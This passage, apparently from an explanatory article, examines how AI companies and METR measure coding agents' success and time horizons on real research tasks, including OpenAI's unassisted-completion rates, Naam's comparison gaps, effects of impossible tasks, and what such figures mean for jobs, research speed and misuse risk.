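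### What AI companies measure in their own work

Data on real tasks would avoid many of these problems, and in 2026 AI companies began to publish some. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. The company grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

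Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can change the published success rate a lot. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 are uncertain, the published rate is 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

How much help the agents received also matters. In the six months before that September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Suppose agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks, 33 of them with human help. The success rate is 60% if we count every success and 27% if we count only the tasks agents completed alone.

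In November OpenAI published figures on how often agents complete tasks without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In September OpenAI had also announced that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with the November figures, because the intern works under human direction and the announcement gives no success rate.

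The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If monitoring rose from 20% to 50% of the tasks researchers gave agents, and this kind of coding made up the rest, the average would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. At OpenAI, the use of agents for monitoring did increase markedly between January and August. The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise in success.

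Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is a share of all the work, not a success rate, and it relies partly on ratings that Claude itself produced.

| | What counts | How human time enters | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | A program accepts the result | Timed attempts or expert estimates | Tasks METR selected |
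| OpenAI, November | The agent finishes without human intervention | Estimates | Tasks researchers chose to delegate |
| Anthropic | Claude does most of the task from a broad prompt, under supervision | Tasks weighted by working time | All AI research and development |

### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Naam compares the horizons converted from Epoch AI's index with internal data from both OpenAI and Google. At 80% success and for the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 41 times Google's figure, which works out at about 9 minutes. Google's figure comes from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October.

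The two numbers in each ratio are not directly comparable. The larger one is converted from index scores, with the errors described earlier. For OpenAI, the smaller one depends on estimates of how long the tasks would take humans, and on which tasks busy researchers chose to hand over. A task also no longer counts as unassisted after a single intervention.

We can check the size of the gap without the index by fitting METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's two success rates. We treat each task in the first group as lasting about 2.8 hours and each task in the second as lasting about 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the groups' ranges.

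| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The October value at 80% is close to OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the crude fit seems reasonable. METR's latest 50% horizon of about 40 hours is 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table. That comparison assumes OpenAI's researchers mostly used a model of similar strength in October. The gap is smaller than 33-fold but still very large, so Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone inside a company.

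Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing far more slowly than the charts imply, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. The 80% horizon in the table also barely grows, but the 50% horizon doubles every five months, which is not much slower than METR's figure of 3.6 months. The agents improved a lot on long tasks and much less on short ones. The 80% values are less reliable than the 50% values because they lie far outside the range of the data. If October's success on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change.

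Failures unrelated to ability could explain why the 80% horizon is so short. Some real tasks are impossible because the instructions are wrong, the data are missing or the idea doesn't work. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. Adding tasks that nobody could complete to the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, shows how much they could matter.

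| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 hours | 71 minutes |
| 10% | 8.3 hours | 23 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| 20% | 5.1 hours | 0 |

If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to a tenth of its value, although the model is as capable as before. The ratio of two 80% horizons is therefore a bad measure of the difference in ability. Impossible tasks explain less of the gap at 50%. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the agents' 50% horizon on the rest would be about 3.5 hours, still less than a tenth of a working week.

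A human comparison would help readers judge the agents' 35%. In METR's original data, people succeeded at almost all 4-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks, partly because they got bored or the pay rewarded giving up early. Nobody has published how often a researcher at OpenAI finishes a colleague's four-hour request in four hours without asking a question. If researchers do so 60% of the time, the agents' 35% looks much better than it would if we assumed that researchers always succeed.

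### When test scores understate ability

Differences in level also matter less if every level is rising quickly. On OpenAI's internal tasks, unassisted success at least doubled in seven months. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will go from 2.2 hours to 40, a full work week, in about 21 months. Even if AI can't do a week's work alone today, people may have less than two years to prepare for AI that can.

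Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. METR's 38 hard tasks were not enough to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. In October, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step. A test whose longest task takes 30 hours could not have shown that a model was capable of original research in mathematics.

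Horizons also give little weight to rare successes. A model that can prove only 1 in 100 open conjectures has a success rate far below 50% on them. But a laboratory that tries it on 300 conjectures can expect about three new theorems. The failures use only computing time because a proof checker rejects them, so in work like this a low success rate is enough to change a field.

These successes are a selected sample, since companies rarely announce the problems their models failed to solve. They show that a model can do something, but not how often. They also provide little evidence about work that is difficult to check. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a formal proof check catches. No program can check a business plan or a choice of research direction in this way.

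### Questions about jobs, research and risk

How well a chart predicts what will happen to a job depends partly on how much of the job resembles the plotted tasks. Epoch AI notes that, by some measures, only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software is a much smaller share. The prediction also depends on how reliable the work has to be, how much of the necessary context is in a form that a model can read, and how long a person would need to check the result.

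When a claim is about research, it matters which steps would still need people. If agents did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go at most five times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. It also matters whether anyone has tested the whole process. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, and still interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff and ran an open-ended research task.

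Questions about risk are different, because a single success may be enough. A model that fails 95% of the time is no use as an accountant, but someone who uses it to attack 1,000 computer systems could still break into about 50. A reader therefore needs to know how many attempts an attacker could make, whether failures would give the attacker away, and whether the testers gave the model the tools and help an attacker would. If the model already solves the hardest task on the plot, the plot can't show where its abilities end.
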